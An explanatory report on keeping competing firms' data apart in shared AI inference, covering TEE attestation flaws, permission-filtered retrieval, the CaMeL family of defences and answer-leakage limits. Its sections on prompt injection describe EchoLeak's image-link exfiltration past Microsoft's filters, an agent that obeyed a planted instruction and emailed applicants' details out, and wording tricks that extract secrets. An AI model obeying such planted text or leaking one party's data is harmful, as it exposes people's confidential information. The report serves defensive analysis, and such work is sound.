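A third fault affected Venice, which resells confidential inference from other companies. A customer's computer encrypts the prompt, but it sends the key used to encrypt the answer outside the encrypted part of the request, in a part that Venice's server always rewrites. An insider at Venice could have substituted another key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow reported this in November, after four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, had missed it.

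Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these three services, a 2025 review of a component called dstack. Large companies can afford more auditing. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit commissioned by Meta that found 28 issues. Meta fixed 16 of them before launch and partly fixed four, and the auditors rated the other eight as minor or purely informational. Finding this many issues in a system from a company with Meta's resources suggests that smaller providers' unaudited systems contain quite a few more.

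### Attacks on the evidence

All of these checks depend on the processor's signing key staying secret. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker with physical access to a server could extract such keys from current Intel and AMD systems. They placed a probe between the processor and a memory module, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Memory encryption on these systems always encrypts the same value at the same address to the same scrambled text. The researchers could work out the key by recording these repetitions while the machine computed signatures.

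An attacker who has sk can produce a valid σ for any hash, nonce and public key. The attacker can then use an ordinary machine to run a program that saves every prompt, and present it to Firm A as the approved version running in a TEE. Chuang and colleagues also used extracted keys to defeat the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs, which worked because the GPU's attestation relies on a trustworthy CPU beside it.

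Intel and AMD do not intend their products to resist this kind of physical attack. The customer therefore relies on the cloud provider for the machine's physical integrity, but not for the secrecy of anything that software can access (Rezabek et al., 2026). This is still an improvement for Firm A, because a dishonest administrator would need to open a server and attach a probe, which is harder to do unnoticed than copying a log file. It is less reassuring if the model runs in a small data centre that Firm A knows nothing about.

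An attacker may not even need access to the provider's building. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can divert a connection so that the customer verifies a legitimate server but encrypts the data for a compromised one. The protocol establishes which software a machine runs but does little to establish which machine it is. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. WhatsApp's system was among those affected. According to Trail of Bits, Meta had already begun to publish the identities of its authorised machines in outside logs. A customer's software could in principle use such a list to reject unknown machines.

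Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that a breakthrough against the underlying cryptography could let attackers forge attestations or decrypt prompts. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but it is not public which algorithms are affected.

### Proving what the software does

Auditors can miss mistakes when they read code, as they did at NEAR AI and Venice. Formal verification replaces this search with a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property in every run the proof covers. Kang's group applies it to confidential inference in a project called Confine, which has two parts.

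The group wrote Verity, a small Qwen3-0.6B service, with verification in mind. They proved that its answers do not depend on anything left over from earlier requests and that each answer returns only through the encrypted channel of the customer who asked. Further proofs cover how the service starts its worker programs and reuses private memory.

For Bastion, Kang's group and the company Intrinsic Technologies used an existing program, llama2.c, without changing it. The program runs Llama-2 models with roughly 700 lines of code. The proof covers the compiled file that the machine executes, so nobody has to trust that the compiler translated the source correctly. It shows that the program cannot create, change or delete any file and can write its output only to one private channel, so the program can't keep a log of Firm A's bid.

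Bastion's proof holds for any weights that fit the layout of the Llama-2-7B model, so tampering with them would not let the model make the program save a copy of the draft. The model could still give Firm A bad advice, because the proof covers where the output goes, not its quality. Verity's proofs also cover whether the service carries out the model's calculations correctly, but a correctly calculated answer can still be bad advice.

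Both parts of Confine need attestation to connect the proof to a real machine. The proof shows how a particular program behaves, and attestation shows that the machine launched that program. Firm A's computer must check the hash against that of the version the researchers verified. If an attacker has extracted the signing key, as in *TEE.fail*, the machine may be running a different program, which the proof doesn't cover. The proof also doesn't apply if the hardware behaves differently from the proof's description of it.

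The programs are also much simpler than a commercial service. llama2.c handles one request at a time on an ordinary processor, without the batching that makes shared models cheap. To give Firm A and Firm B the same assurance on a shared model, a provider would need proofs covering continuous batching, cache reuse and several GPUs, in software that its engineers keep changing. It could start by verifying a smaller piece, such as the code that decides what may leave the TEE. If that code can send out only encrypted answers, each to the customer who asked, a bug elsewhere in the engine can't write Firm A's draft to a log, but it could still put part of the draft into Firm B's answer.

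## Keeping one firm's documents out of another's answers

Premise 3 requires that Firm A's text never enter the context of Firm B's requests. A TEE can't guarantee this. The premise is easy to satisfy if the context holds only the provider's instructions and what Firm B typed. It is harder to satisfy when the software also adds text from elsewhere, as it does for search, memory and tools.

### Search, memory and tools

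Retrieval software cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way, then copies the passages with the closest lists into the model's context. Who owns a passage has no effect on this calculation. If an industry platform keeps both builders' files in one index and Firm B asks how much to allow per metre for lining a tunnel in wet clay, the closest match may well be Firm A's estimate for the same tunnel.

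To measure how often this happens, Arceo and Narsing filled an index with 300 invented documents, 100 each for a finance, an engineering and a legal department. They then sent 300 questions in which a user from one department asked about another's material. Without a permission check, 98–100% of the questions returned at least one passage the user had no right to see. The figure is so high partly because the questions were deliberately about other departments' files. But two builders bidding for the same tunnel would ask about the same subjects without any bad intent.

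Some assistants also save notes from one conversation and add them to later ones. A note filed under "tunnel" instead of under the firm's name could reach both bidders. Permissions can change during a conversation, so the software has to check them again at every turn. If a freelance estimator works for Firm A in the morning and Firm B in the afternoon, and keeps the same conversation open, Firm A's passages are still in the context.

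Tools are programs that the model can call, for example to query a database, and their output also goes into the context. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in late 2024. Arceo and Narsing point out that a tool often runs with the AI agent's access rights instead of the user's. An agent that can open every customer's project files may then open Firm A's files for a user at Firm B. Gaire and colleagues add that an attacker can plant text in a shared file, where it can persist and affect other sessions and agents.

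In June 2025 Asana, which sells project-management software, found a bug in its month-old MCP server that could have shown one organisation's data to users at another. No outside attack was involved, according to UpGuard (2025). Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that the bug affected about 1,000 customers and that the data at risk included comments and uploaded files. Asana kept the server offline from 5 to 17 June while it fixed the problem, according to SANS's *NewsBites*.

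### A rule in the prompt or a filter before it

Suppose the search about tunnel lining finds five passages. One comes from a public manual. Two come from Firm B's old bids, which allowed $36,000 per metre, and two from Firm A's current estimate, which allows $31,000.

A developer could put all five passages into the context with the rule "do not show Firm A's files to Firm B". The model processes the rule, the passages and Firm B's question as one stream of tokens. Training makes it likely to follow the rule but doesn't guarantee that it will. Firm B could try to get around the rule by claiming to be auditing both companies, or by asking for a translation of everything above. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* in December 2025 that current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". Developers can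 train models to tell the two apart, or scan for suspicious text, but the NCSC, quoted in The Record, describes such methods as an attempt to overlay the distinction on a technology that lacks it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the agency's view that the problem may never be fully solved.

The rule can fail even if the model follows it, because answers to other requests can reveal a secret, as Fairoze and colleagues found. For example, a model that never mentions Firm A might still suggest $32,000 to Firm B by drawing on Firm A's documents, when Firm B's own records support $36,000.

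With a filter, the server takes Firm B's identity from its login, not from anything in the question. The search considers only passages labelled "Firm B" or "public", and three come back. The context would be the same if Firm A had estimated $25,000 or had no file at all, so no wording of the question can extract Firm A's figure from it. Arceo and Narsing write the set of passages that may enter the context as

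{d in D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit},

where D is the whole index, q the question, θ the cut-off for relevance, and P(u, d) the decision on whether user u may read document d. The rule in the prompt amounts to dropping the second condition and hoping that the model makes up for it. Training permissions into the weights would also leave enforcement to the model's behaviour.

The software should apply the filter during the search. If it picks the five closest passages first and then removes the forbidden ones, Firm B may be left with nothing. In Arceo and Narsing's test of this method, the share of relevant passages that remained after filtering fell from 100% in an index of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000, because other owners' passages filled the list. The method also leaks information, because if Firm B normally gets five passages and this time gets one, it can infer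 that somebody else has four closer ones on the subject.

### Three layers and a shared model

Arceo and Narsing build their filter into a design with three layers. The first labels each document with its owner as it enters the index. The second checks permissions before the search and again on each passage. The third is a single model that serves everybody. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything it reads, so the first two layers have to provide the protection. Because builders share models, five builders that each want the same two models need two deployments instead of ten.

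With the filter on, none of the 300 questions returned a forbidden passage. Neither did any of 90 further attempts to trick the system, for example by claiming a false role, although 62–80% of those succeeded without the filter. The permission check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, which is negligible when an answer takes several seconds. Zero leaks in 300 questions shows only that the true leak rate is probably below 1%. The design is stronger evidence, because the model never receives the forbidden passages and so can't repeat them.

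The filter has to run on the provider's server. Arceo and Narsing also measured zero leakage when the customer's own program called the filtered search, but a dishonest customer could change that program to skip the filter. In their tests, moving the work to the server added about three seconds per answer and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under load.

Their claim that firms can then share the model safely also depends on premises 1 and 2, because the filter controls only the context. Firm A's $31,000 figure could still reach Firm B through weights trained on Firm A's bids or through a misdirected KV cache.

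The filter also depends on correct labels, and ordinary office mistakes can make them wrong. Suppose a subcontractor who prices work for both builders accidentally uploads Firm A's enquiry to Firm B's folder. The software labels it "Firm B", so it passes every later check for use in Firm B's answers.

### What a 92% defence rate means for a trade secret

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, tested a stricter arrangement, in which each department of a company has its own copy of the model and its own database. No prompt got one department's data out of another's model. The researchers also ran 55 tests against the surrounding infrastructure and report that the defences held in 92% of them. Two of 35 attempts to obtain a database password succeeded, and two of 20 log entries exposed data across departments,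 but none of these failures involved the model.

Even a low success rate is serious here, because a trade secret is lost the first time a rival reads it, and the rival can try more than once. If every attempt on a password had an independent 2-in-35 chance, a rival would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within 12 attempts and about a 95% chance within 50. Real attempts are not independent, because a weak password may be guessed at once while a strong one withstands thousands of guesses. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on how many weak passwords the test included. It is also imprecise, since two successes in 35 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

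Firm A would learn more from the list of failures than from the average. Strong, separate passwords and logs that leave out customers' text would address most of these failures.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether their system erased a conversation when it ended, under conditions such as crashes and lost connections. The average success rate was 76.75% across four kinds of failure. Files survived in seven of the 60 runs that tested deletion on the user's device or on the server. This was partly because the program sent its deletion request to the server only once, so if the network failed at that moment, the data stayed.

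### Instructions in another firm's document

A permission filter lets through everything Firm B is entitled to read, including documents that other firms have sent it. Suppose Firm A emails a quote for drilling on one of Firm B's projects. If the quote contains a hidden instruction to rank this offer first, the model may follow it, which is called prompt injection. The Record describes the same trick in a job application, with hidden instructions for the screening software to approve the candidate for interview.

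Prompt injection can also carry data out of a firm. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw that the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. An outsider sent the employee a normal-looking email that contained instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked about an internal matter, retrieval brought the email and confidential files into the same context. Copilot followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the outsider.

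The attack got past Microsoft's detector for injected instructions, its filter for outside links and its list of permitted websites. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and knew of no customer who had been attacked through it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US national vulnerability database gave 7.5. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. In that attack, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own network monitoring might have recorded nothing.

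EchoLeak required an outsider's text and confidential files in the same context, as well as a way to send data out. Reddy and Gujral recommend strictly separating outside emails from internal documents, but acknowledge that this makes the assistant less useful.

Read strictly, premise 3 would rule out EchoLeak because it bars all of Firm A's text from Firm B's context. But builders have to read each other's quotes. For documents that Firm A sends on purpose, a weaker requirement is more realistic. The text may enter Firm B's context, but it must not determine which actions the system takes or where Firm B's data goes.

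### Separating the plan from the documents

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed doing this with two models, one that plans and one that reads. Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose Firm B asks CaMeL to find the price in Firm A's quote and email it to Firm B's finance director.

1. The planning model sees only Firm B's request, not the quote. It writes a short program that opens the quote, extracts the price and emails it to the director.
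2. A second model reads the quote and returns the price. It can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, such as one that forbids sending Firm B's costs to an outside address.

A hidden instruction in the quote can't add an email to Firm A, because the program was complete before any model read the quote. The instruction can still make the second model return a false price.

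This protection makes some tasks impossible. A plan made in advance can't cover unforeseen steps, so a request such as "read the client's letter and do what it asks" almost inevitably fails. Estimates of how many tasks are lost vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, a standard set of office-type tasks with planted attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own, less rigid defence.

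Two other evaluations help explain the spread. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used industrial maintenance tasks and switched the label policies off, so they measured only the penalty from planning in advance. Garby and colleagues used AgentDojo's banking tasks and measured the additional penalty from the label checks.

| Measured by | Model | Restriction added | Tasks completed before | After |
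| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Planning in advance | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | Planning in advance | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Planning in advance | 64.3% | 20.5% |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Label checks | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues | MiMo-v2.5 | Label checks | 70.8% | 37.5% |

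The five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested lost an average of 21.6 percentage points when they planned in advance, though the strongest models tended to lose less. The label checks are a bigger problem for Firm B. They keep its confidential figures from going to the wrong place, but they also roughly halved the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

Firm B may still need outside defences even if its model resists known attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo with no outside defence, while 36% of them succeeded against GPT-4.1. But they caution that these attacks do not adapt to the model, and that a large red-teaming exercise found successful attacks against every leading model it tested. A rival with a contract at stake could keep rewording its quote until an attack worked.

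### Gaps in CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent fetched the records, the second summarised them, and the third sent messages. The third agent treated the summary it received as a request from its user, obeyed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' version, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and none with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced completed work by 3.2 points more than ordinary CaMeL did.

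Garby and colleagues found mistakes in how CaMeL, the defence whose restart loop could leak secrets, tracks labels. Suppose a program sets x to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if Firm B's secret price is below $5 million. Otherwise the change never runs and x keeps its public label, although its value now reveals that the price is at least $5 million. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that rule out this kind of tracking error. With its checks always on, Randori completed up to 36 of 48 banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

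In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori allows a plan to mark a particular source as trusted in advance, and this plan had marked the file. Without that option, the agent blocked the attack but also couldn't pay genuine bills from files. Data-flow rules can establish that a price came from Firm A's quote, but not that the price is honest.

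Other gaps lie outside the interpreter. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL does not inspect its final output, so a summary could repeat a planted request to forward a file, and an employee might do it. They also warn that a company with hundreds of tools has to write and maintain a policy for each one. They suggest asking users to confirm only risky actions, because people who see too many warnings approve them without reading. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The defended agent uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one, and an altered image could still get past the strongest checks on what the screen showed.

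Any policy has to run where the agent can't change it. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) put many agents inside one TEE, each in its own sandbox. A more privileged layer, which the agents can't write to, checks their tool calls and messages. This design both controls data flow and protects against the cloud operator, but it does not cover side channels.

For a simple job like reading a rival's quote, Firm B can get much of CaMeL's benefit without using it. It can put the quote in a separate request, with no confidential files and no tools, and ask only for the price and completion date. Ordinary software then checks that the answer is a number and a date and compares them with Firm B's figures. A hidden instruction in the quote could still produce a wrong number, so somebody should check the original before signing, but it could not expose Firm B's data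 because the context would contain none.

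## Using a model as a trusted intermediary between firms

A permission filter doesn't help when two firms want the model to read both their files. In the tunnel example, one request contains both builders' crew schedules, but each firm should learn only whether their spare crews would cover the work. The firms deliberately give up premise 3, so Firm A's protection has to come from limits on the answer and on how often Firm B can ask.

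Firms have traditionally hired somebody neutral for such jobs, for example an accountant who reads both schedules and reports "yes" or "no". Cryptographers call such a person a trusted third party and look for ways to do without one. In Andrew Yao's millionaires' problem, from 1982, two people want to find out who is richer without revealing how much they own. Yao showed they can do it by exchanging encrypted messages. Shumailov and colleagues propose using a language model as the trusted third party instead.

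### An agreed model, prompt and set of answers

They call their proposal a trusted capable model environment. The parties agree on four things before anyone submits data. For the millionaires' problem, these might be:

- a model, such as Google's open-weight Gemma
- a prompt that tells it to answer "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise
- a limit on inputs, which must be 32-bit whole numbers (0 to about 4.3 billion)
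- a limit on outputs, which must be either "first" or "second"

Software outside the model enforces both limits, so a longer answer never reaches either party.

As in cryptography, the answer should be correct, and nobody should learn more about another party's data than the answer reveals.

Shumailov and colleagues set two requirements besides statelessness. First, fixed rules must control what information goes in and out, and the parties must be able to verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. Second, the model must be capable of the task and trustworthy, which includes vetting it for backdoors beforehand. In 2025 they considered all three requirements, including statelessness, only partly achievable.

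Full compliance might look like an imagined chip with the model built into it. The parties would X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, run it inside a cage that blocks radio signals, erase its memory after each use and let it output only a number from 1 to 10. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the practical substitute, but the parties can fully check what runs inside it only if the code and the weights are open. Open weights let Firm B test inputs on its own copy until it finds one that misleads the model.

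### Circuits and language models

Secure multi-party computation, the family of methods that Yao started, needs no trusted model. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of two companies that want to know how many age groups they both sell to, without revealing which ones.

1. Each company writes its age groups as a row of ones and zeros. With five groups, a company that targets the two youngest has the row 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.
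2. The companies agree on a circuit that compares the rows position by position and counts the places where both have a one.
3. The first company encrypts the circuit and its own row, and sends them to the second.
4. The second company obtains the keys that match its own row, through a procedure that does not show the first company which keys it took.
5. It runs the encrypted circuit and gets an encrypted count, which the first company's key unlocks.

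The privacy of this method depends on mathematics, and a small circuit probably takes less computation than running a language model. Larger circuits take more, though, and someone has to write the circuit, which is hard when the input is a builder's schedule spread over spreadsheets and emails with notes such as "crew 4 free if the bridge job slips".

In principle, the firms could use multi-party computation to run an entire language model as an encrypted circuit. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, ran a model with 7 billion weights on test questions in three ways. Each question took 0.053 seconds on a trusted third party's machine, 0.054 seconds in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and 12.3 seconds with multi-party computation, which also required the two machines to exchange about 39 GB of data per question.

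A circuit computes the agreed function exactly, while a model may get it wrong. Shumailov and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 1.5 Flash whether 1,000 small graphs were correctly coloured, with no two connected points the same colour. It was right 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were correct, but it approved only 14% of the correct ones. The prompt may have reduced its accuracy, because it numbered the colours 1 to 3 but gave an example using 0 to 2. The model also dates from 2024, so a buyer can infer little from its score about the models of late 2026.

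The same model more often succeeded in writing a program that checked the colouring. This suggests that each builder could use the model separately to turn its own messy schedule into a table of free crews per week, and then check the table. A small encrypted circuit could then add the two tables and compare the total with what the tunnel needs. No request would contain both firms' data, so premise 3 would hold again. The firms would need a shared context only for questions that can't be reduced to a table, such as whether their construction methods are compatible.

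### How much an answer can reveal

If an answer has k possible values, it reveals at most log₂ k bits. Let X be Firm A's secret and Y the answer. The information that Y gives about X, written I(X; Y), is the average drop in Firm B's uncertainty about X when it learns Y. Then

I(X; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ k,

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before it arrives. An answer can't remove more uncertainty than there was about the answer itself, and that uncertainty is greatest when all k values are equally likely.

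In the millionaires' problem k = 2, so one comparison of two 32-bit bids reveals at most one bit. This limit holds however the model behaves. Even if Firm B takes control of the model by hiding an instruction in its own file, the model can output only one of two words. The instruction could still make the answer false, so the limit protects Firm A's secrets but doesn't guarantee that Firm A gets a correct answer.

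The limit is an average, so a single answer can reveal more. If Firm B asks whether Firm A's bid is exactly $46,200,000, a "yes" reveals the whole bid. Such a lucky guess is rare, and a related limit applies to Firm B's overall chance of naming the bid correctly. A question with k possible answers can multiply that chance by at most k, because Firm B can prepare only one best guess for each answer. A yes-or-no question can therefore at most double it.

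A series of m answers, each with k possible values, can reveal at most m × log₂ k bits. If Firm B can choose a new number for every comparison, it can halve the range of possible bids each time and will know the exact bid after 32 comparisons.

In a real tender, Firm B would need far fewer than 32 comparisons. From the documents and its own costs, it may already know that Firm A will bid between $40 million and $50 million. Five comparisons reduce this range to $312,500, less than 1% of the price, so even a limit of five questions would let Firm B undercut Firm A easily. The firms therefore have to base the limit on what a rival doesn't already know, which they can only estimate.

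A better rule makes each firm commit to one number before the first comparison and keep it until the tender closes. Repeating a comparison of the same two numbers reveals nothing new. Someone still has to enforce the rule across all of a firm's accounts. A stateless model doesn't retain earlier questions, so the software around it has to keep a record. The record can hold hashes and a count instead of the bids.

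The firms also have to count everything Firm B can observe as part of the answer. If the system may return an error as well as "yes" or "no", k is 3 and the limit is 1.58 bits. If Firm B can also distinguish eight response times, k is 24 and the limit is 4.6 bits.

The answer format can also let too much information through. For the age-group task, Shumailov and colleagues suggest that the model may return any decimal number. A standard 32-bit decimal can carry about 32 bits, while a company's whole list of five age groups contains only five bits, so a manipulated model could encode the entire list in the digits. Allowing only the whole numbers from 0 to 5 gives k = 6 and reduces the limit to 2.6 bits.

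For free text, the limit is too high to protect anything. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token answer could carry about 3,300 bits, enough for a hundred 32-bit prices, so protection depends on what the model writes.

### The first full implementation

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that allows free-text answers and tries to keep secrets out of them. Duddu and He call it the first design and implementation of its kind. It runs inside a TEE with one NVIDIA H100, and they tested it on three tasks.

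- **Questions about a private document.** One party submits a document and the others ask about it. A passage on Old English might contain the secret place names Tyne and Mercia, while a permitted question asks in which century the Vikings conquered the region. The test data had 250 documents and 1,250 questions.
- **Comparison of private sets.** Several parties submit lists and learn only which categories they have in common. For example, three parties who list the drugs they prescribe might learn that all of them use anticoagulants. The test used 250 short encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.
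- **Search of a private database.** One party supplies the records and others ask questions that some of them answer. The test database had 1,000 passages and 250 questions.

The answers came from three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Ministral-8B, gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, checked them.

The first defence is adversarial training. As the model processes a document, a program adds a small disturbance to the numbers inside the network, choosing the one most likely to make a secret come out. Training then adjusts an adapter so that the secret stays unlikely in spite of the disturbance. In symbols, it looks for the adapter weights θ that minimise

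average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log(1 − P(secret | x, q, δ)) ] + β × KL(trained model ‖ original model),

where x is the document, q the question, δ the disturbance and ε its maximum size. The first term is close to zero when the secret is unlikely and grows without limit as it becomes certain. The KL term measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets how strongly training resists such movement. Without this term, training could produce a model that keeps secrets by giving useless answers.

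The second defence uses Qwen3-8B to check the finished answer for secrets, including paraphrased ones. If the model finds none, the system releases the answer unchanged. Otherwise, it rewrites the answer with the same model to remove the secret. If the model's verdict is unreadable, the system treats the answer as if it contained a secret.

The system also issues signed statements of what it did. Six types cover the model's weights, each party's input, the answer, the monitor's verdict, any rewrite and, for the database task, the scan of the records. They let Firm A confirm that the agreed model processed the schedule Firm A submitted and that the monitor checked the result. The statement about inputs contains only a hash, so it commits Firm B to its schedule without revealing it, but it can't show that the schedule is true.

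Signing one statement per firm would be slow, so the hardware signs a single combined hash. With four parties, where each L is a hash of one party's question and answer, the TEE signs

root = H(H(L_A, L_B), H(L_C, L_D)).

The third party receives L_C, L_D and the combined hash of the first two leaves. It can then recompute the root and check the signature without learning anyone else's question or answer.

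### Leakage before and after each defence

Duddu and He tried three kinds of question. Ordinary questions asked for information the task allowed. Adversarial questions were generated by automatic methods that search for wording that makes the model reveal a secret. Indirect questions asked the model to describe a secret or spell it out. The table shows how often the answers revealed a secret, verbatim or paraphrased, as a range across the three models.

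| Task | Questions | Model alone | After adversarial training | With monitor and rewriting too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document | Ordinary | 0–2% | 6–12% | 0–2% |
| Document | Adversarial | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
| Document | Indirect | 49–66% | 19–34% | 2–5% |
| Sets | Ordinary | 6–21% | 9–11% | 2–4% |
| Sets | Adversarial | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% |
| Sets | Indirect | 15–64% | 10–14% | 3–4% |
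| Database | Ordinary | 0–9% | 2–14% | 0–1% |
| Database | Adversarial | 80–100% | 4–23% | 0–3% |
| Database | Indirect | 67–100% | 13–89% | 1–5% |

The "model alone" column describes an unprotected model inside a TEE. The TEE keeps the host from reading Firm A's document, but a rival who is allowed to question the model can extract secrets from its context with the right wording. Fairoze and colleagues found that even models that refused every direct request leaked hidden numbers, so such refusals are little assurance that the document is safe.

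Adversarial training sharply reduced leaks under attack but increased leakage in some cases. In the document task, all three models leaked more often when answering ordinary questions. In the database task, gemma's leakage under indirect questions rose from 67% to 89%. The monitor and the rewriting brought that down to 5%, so the low figures in the last column depend heavily on them.

The defences usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Duddu and He scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, the score fell by no more than 0.033 or rose slightly. In the ninth, gemma on the set task, it fell from 0.778 to 0.638. Scores on general-knowledge and common-sense tests fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Without the defences, the models scored only 0.64 to 0.81 on the three tasks, which would worry a builder more than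 the loss from the defences.

A model took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question about a document. The monitor added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29.4. An answer that needed no rewrite therefore took about 11 seconds, and a rewritten one took about 40. After a one-time hash of the model's weights, which took about a minute, the signed statements added less than 0.2% to the running time.

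This difference in delay can reveal information. Duddu and He make the main model produce a fixed number of tokens, so the length of an answer does not affect its timing. But if the service releases clean answers as soon as they are ready, Firm B can tell from a 30-second delay that the monitor found a secret in the draft answer. Firm B could then test a guess about Firm A by wording a question so that a secret appears in the draft only if the guess is true. The service would have to hold every answer for about 40 seconds to prevent this.

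Database searches are slower still. Normal retrieval reads only the most relevant records, so someone who can see which records the machine reads could identify a relevant one 63% of the time. The system reads every record in the same order for each question, which reduces that rate to 5%. At 1.9 to 3.2 seconds per record, a search of 1,000 records would take half an hour to an hour. Several parties can share one scan, but Duddu and He consider databases of more than 100,000 records impractical.

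### Secrets that nobody listed

All these leakage figures count only secrets listed in advance. Duddu and He made their lists with Microsoft Presidio, a program that marks names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. If the program misses an item, training doesn't protect it, the monitor doesn't check for it, and the test doesn't count it when it leaks. Duddu and He acknowledge that the reported rates are therefore lower bounds.

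A builder's most valuable secrets include its price, profit margin and crew numbers. Firm A could add these to the list, but it would struggle to include everything from which a competitor could infer them. For example, Firm B could learn something about Firm A's labour costs from a remark that the schedule relies on night shifts, even if the remark mentions nothing on the list.

The tests also left out some of the hardest cases. Duddu and He removed every question whose correct answer overlapped with a secret, so that accuracy and confidentiality never conflicted, but in business they often do. For example, whether the two firms have enough crews between them depends on the numbers that Firm A wants to hide.

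Another weakness is that Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, as both the monitor and the judge. String matching can find secrets that appear word for word, but finding paraphrases takes a model. They chose Qwen3-8B as the judge because it came from a different family than the three models that wrote the answers. But a paraphrase that gets past the monitor may well get past the judge too, and the test then counts the answer as safe.

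In the set task, the judge and string matching gave the same leakage rates, to two decimal places, for every model at every stage, even on questions that asked for secrets to be described or spelled out. Perhaps no leaks of that kind occurred, but the rates would also match if the judge had missed them. Human reviewers could settle this by checking a sample of the answers.

In a separate test on 200 records, the monitor caught between 75% and 98% of the leaks, depending on the task and model. Duddu and He also tried attacks designed to get past both the model and the monitor, and found them ineffective after adversarial training. Even so, if each question had an independent 3% chance of causing a leak, Firm B would have an even chance of a leak after 23 questions.

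For confidential prices, limiting the model to a short list of permitted answers is safer than using a monitor, because the list's guarantee covers secrets nobody thought to list. Free text is more suitable when the firms partly trust each other and mainly want to avoid accidental disclosure. In the document task, ordinary questions revealed listed secrets in at most 2% of answers, even without the defences.

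### When the agreed answer is illegal

Two firms that take pricing advice from a shared system may be fixing prices through a common agent, even if the system works perfectly and encrypts their data. Encryption is not a defence to price fixing. For example, Firm A and Firm B might each receive a weekly answer on whether to raise prices. This could still be price fixing, although neither firm sees the other's figures and each answer reveals at most one bit.

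American courts are dealing with a similar arrangement in the case of RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield, Allows RealPage Rent-Pricing Case to Move* (Nguyen, 2026) summarises the allegations of the federal government and several states, which sued in 2024. The plaintiffs say landlords had to give RealPage private information about their rents, discounts and soon-to-be-vacant flats. RealPage allegedly pooled this information, used it to recommend rents to competing landlords and pushed them to accept the recommendations automatically.

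The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two unlawful agreements by landlords, one to share sensitive data through RealPage and one to use software designed to align their prices. The second allegation does not depend on any landlord learning a competitor's figures, so stronger confidentiality would not address it. RealPage disputes that the software did any harm. Its lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the company's past use of aggregated, anonymised data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

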